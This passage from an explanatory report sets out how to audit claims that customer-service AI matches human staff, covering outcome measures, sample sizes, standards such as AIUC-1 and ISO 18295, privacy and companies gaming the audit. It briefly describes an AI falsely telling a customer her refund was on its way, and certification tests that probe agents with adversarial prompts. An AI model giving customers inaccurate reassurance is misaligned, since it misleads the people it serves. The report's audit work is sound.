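- reversals, where the company later overturns what the AI or the agent decided
- the payment or delivery itself, such as whether the refund reached the account

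Each of these measures is incomplete. A low repeat-contact rate can mean that customers gave up, and complaint counts miss many problems because few people complain. Reversals show only the mistakes that someone noticed. The payment record is the strongest evidence in a refund case, but there is none for a question about which size to order. Together the measures are much harder to misread than any one alone, because an AI that only sounds reassuring might lower repeat contacts, but the payment record would still show that a refund was missing.

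Expert reviewers also read a random sample of transcripts from both groups, with the order and payment records beside them, so that they don't repeat the mistake of the language models that judge only the conversation. The auditor picks the sample, because a company could leave out embarrassing chats. Two reviewers should judge each transcript separately, and the report should give their rate of agreement, since the readers of Samsung's chats often disagreed. Reviewers may recognise the AI's style even if the auditor removes names and greetings, so the comparison can't be fully blind.

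With 500 transcripts from each group and about 80% correct answers, the margin of error on the difference is about five points. That is too wide to support a two-point margin, but reviewing the transcripts would show which kinds of problem the AI gets wrong and whether the log describes contacts accurately.

#### The auditor's independence

The auditor needs the right to publish without the company's approval. The US Social Security audit shows why, since a measure of total waiting time disappeared from the draft after the agency reviewed it. The company should still see the draft, because it may find mistakes. It can put its objections in a published reply, and the auditor can list every change made after the review.

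The report should then include the definitions, the dates, the number of customers in each group, the results for each kind of problem and any survey response rates. The Pieces settlement in Texas lets the company choose between disclosing its method and hiring an auditor, but a parity claim needs both a published definition and someone to check the claim against the records.

### How many contacts the audit needs

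The number of contacts depends on how common the outcome is and how small a shortfall the audit has to rule out. For two groups of equal size with the same expected rate, the usual formula is:

contacts per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ Δ²

Here p is the expected rate and Δ is the non-inferiority margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing to 2.5% for an AI that is worse than the staff by exactly the margin. The 1.28 gives an AI that truly equals the staff a 90% chance of passing.

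With Taobao's repeat-contact rate of 38% and a margin of two points, p × (1 − p) is 0.2356 and Δ² is 0.0004, so the required sample is about 12,400 contacts in each group. The table shows how this number changes with other assumptions.

| Outcome | Expected rate | Margin | Contacts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | 38% | 2 points | 12,400 |
| Repeat contact | 38% | 5 points | 2,000 |
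| Repeat contact, if the AI is truly 1 point worse | 38% | 2 points | 49,500 |
| Satisfied customer | 80% | 2 points | 8,400 ratings, or 56,000 contacts if 15% respond |
| Serious error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Serious error | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 210,000 |

The third row applies to companies whose AI is slightly worse but still acceptable. An AI that is one point behind should pass a test that allows a two-point gap, but the audit needs four times as many contacts to show this reliably.

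Satisfaction is the most expensive of the common outcomes because most contacts produce no rating. Even 56,000 contacts wouldn't remove non-response bias.

These numbers are small for Klarna, whose figures for the assistant's first month imply about 115,000 chats a day in total. It could fill two groups of 12,400 in about five hours, and two groups of 56,000 in about a day. A real test should run for several weeks so that it includes weekends, paydays and sales. Over four weeks, a holdout of 12,400 chats handled by people would be about 0.4% of Klarna's total.

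The holdout can be smaller still if nearly everyone else goes to the AI, because the AI's rate is then known almost exactly. With 20 customers in the AI group for each one in the holdout, the audit needs about 6,500 chats handled by human agents. But chats handled by the same agent tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than the formula assumes. If differences between agents account for 1% of the variation and each agent takes 100 chats, the holdout has to be about twice as large. The shop should therefore spread the holdout over many agents.

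A shop with 1,000 contacts a month would need about two years to collect two groups of 12,400, and by then it would probably be using a different AI. It could instead accept a five-point margin and finish in four months. Its vendor could also run the same test at hundreds of small clients and publish the combined result. Intercom has enough clients to do this, although the average might not apply to any one shop.

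#### Rare but serious errors

A two-point margin is far too wide for errors that are rare but very harmful, such as telling a customer that she has no right to a refund she is owed, or sending one person's details to another. If staff made a serious error in one contact in 1,000, an AI that made one in 50 would err 20 times as often and still be less than two points behind. At Klarna's volume, that AI would make about 2,300 serious errors a day if it took every chat.

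The rarer such errors are, the smaller the margin has to be. To show that the AI's error rate is less than double a human rate of one in 10,000, the audit needs about 210,000 contacts in each group. Someone also has to read the transcripts to recognise the errors, and at five minutes each, reading all 420,000 would take 35,000 hours.

The auditor can cut this work by reading every contact that was followed by a complaint, a reversal or a return, along with a random sample of the rest. Knowing what share of each group was read, the auditor can then estimate the total number of errors. This works well if most serious errors lead to one of those events, but the estimate is unreliable when customers believe a wrong answer and never come back, because each such error found in the random sample would count as hundreds.

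### What existing standards and certificates check

Companies can already get several kinds of outside checks, and buyers may mistake one of them for evidence that an AI performs as well as people.

The international standard for contact centres, ISO 18295, came out in 2017, before language models answered customers. Its first part sets service requirements for centres of all sizes, in all sectors and on all channels, with performance metrics "as and where required" (ISO, 2017). The second part is for organisations that employ contact centres, in-house or outsourced (BSI, *Customer contact centres*, 2017). Under Austrian Standards' *Contact centre certification scheme*, the certification body agrees the scope and locations with the centre, then sends a lead auditor and, if needed, technical auditors. The audit checks how a centre is run, so a centre could meet the standard with good staff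 and a mediocre AI. In April 2026 ISO marked the first part for revision, which would be a good opportunity to add separate results for AI.

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. An auditor checks the controls each year, and the start-up repeats technical tests every quarter. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, the auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent has to withstand thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. The reliability tests cover made-up answers and unauthorised actions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

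These tests are useful for a company whose AI can see customers' data and issue refunds, and Fin's website recommends the certificate to customer-service teams for that reason. But an agent that never leaks data or invents an answer can still fail to solve most problems, and AIUC-1 doesn't compare the agent with staff. The standard's logging requirement would still help an outcome audit. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists records of the agent's actions and outputs, and a duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

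Zeltser's doubts about AIUC-1 mostly concern who controls it. The vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. The start-up behind it writes the rules, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. The founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. That is a fair point about accidents that lead to an insurance claim, but a customer who gives up on a refund will rarely cause one. Spanish companies also choose and pay their auditors, although a national body accredits the auditors.

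For companies listed in the United States, the most relevant rules on published metrics are in the SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis* (2020), which covers the part of a financial report where executives explain the results. According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), the regulator expects companies to define each metric clearly and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. Companies also need internal controls, which Presto didn't have, over such figures. The guidance doesn't require anyone outside the company to recalculate the figures.

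The guidance's strongest principle could be the regulator's statement, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2020), that published metrics "should not deviate materially from metrics used to manage" the company. If Klarna's managers use results for each type of problem to decide which chats need a person, there is a good argument that investors should see those results too, instead of a single "on-par" claim. The guidance couldn't have applied to the original claim, which Klarna made in a press release before the company was listed.

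In mystery shopping, the oldest of these methods, a company or regulator hires people to pose as customers with a prepared problem and record what happens. Because the shoppers know the right answer, they can test directly whether the service gives it. The same shoppers can take the same problem to the AI and to staff, which removes differences in case mix. But the problems are invented and usually simple, and a few hundred visits can't detect a gap of two percentage points between the AI and staff. Shoppers also have no money at stake, so they can't imitate an angry customer very well.

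The refund case shows how little these checks overlap. The AI told a customer that her money was on its way even though the warehouse had never scanned the coat.

| Check | Would it have caught the wrong answer? |
|---|---|
| Spanish audit | Only if the company had recorded the case as a complaint and then missed a deadline |
| ISO 18295 | Only if the centre's own quality control had found it |
| AIUC-1 | Possibly, if the tests included a return missing from the records |
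| US guidance on metrics | No, but readers might learn that the company counted the chat as resolved |
| Mystery shopping | Only if a shopper had returned a coat that the warehouse then lost |
| Outcome audit | Yes, if it linked the chat to the customer's return and the payment record |

### Cost, privacy and other objections

A large company can easily afford an outcome audit. At the $8 per human conversation in Fin's guide for buyers, a holdout of 12,400 chats costs about $99,000, before subtracting what the AI would have cost. Two reviewers who each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 transcripts need about 330 hours in total. By comparison, Klarna said its assistant had saved $60 million. Cost is a much stronger objection for a small shop, because even a test with a five-point margin costs about $16,000 for the holdout alone. Demanding an audit from a shop that uses an AI without publicizing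 it would be unreasonable, but a vendor that uses a resolution rate to sell its AI to thousands of shops could afford one.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty, since service chats contain addresses, bank details and sometimes health information. The auditor can work on the company's own systems, see a code instead of a name, and publish only totals. But someone must match the code to the payment record, and the company must keep transcripts until reviewers have read them. Under the Spanish law, a company that records a complaint call must keep the recording only until it has told the customer the outcome, which may be months before an annual audit. Sampling transcripts every week would solve this without requiring the company to store them all for a year.

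Companies may also object that an audit would expose trade secrets. An outcome audit needs the log, the results and the routing rule, but not the AI's code or instructions. Competitors would learn how often the AI succeeds, but companies usually advertise that already. The routing rule is the most sensitive item, and the auditor could inspect it without publishing it. Outcome definitions aren't very secret either, since Intercom and Zendesk publish theirs on their help pages.

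Random assignment raises an ethical question, because one of the two groups will probably get worse service. If the AI's repeat-contact rate is two percentage points higher, the test will cause about 250 extra repeat contacts among the 12,400 customers assigned to it. A company that skips the test and gives the AI a million contacts a year would cause 20,000 extra a year and not know it. The test is therefore the fairer choice if the company would use the AI anyway. It is harder to defend when the company has good reason to think one option is worse, or when a mistake could leave someone without electricity. Such contacts should go to whichever option is safer, and the auditor should be able to stop the test early if serious errors accumulate.

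Customers randomly assigned to staff as a holdout group might wait longer than those sent to the AI, which usually answers at once. The audit should measure that wait and report it as part of the human service, since it is what customers would get. A company could make its AI look better by understaffing the holdout, so the report should also give the number of agents on duty and their experience.

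A company could game the audit by giving the AI easier questions during the test, putting its weakest agents in the holdout, or improving the AI for a month and then switching to a cheaper version. If the AI has to meet a target for repeat contacts, the company could make the contact button harder to find. A permanent holdout makes most of these tricks harder to sustain, because the company doesn't know which weeks the auditor will examine and would have to keep the tricks up all year. The auditor can also assign customers to the two groups at random, so nobody at the company can move a difficult customer to the other group.

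Staff will often know when they are in a holdout, because they will start getting questions that the AI normally answers. They may try harder than usual, especially if they think their jobs depend on the result, as they did at Commonwealth Bank. That would make the AI look worse than it would against their ordinary work. The effect should fade if the holdout continues for months, and the auditor can check by comparing early results with later ones.
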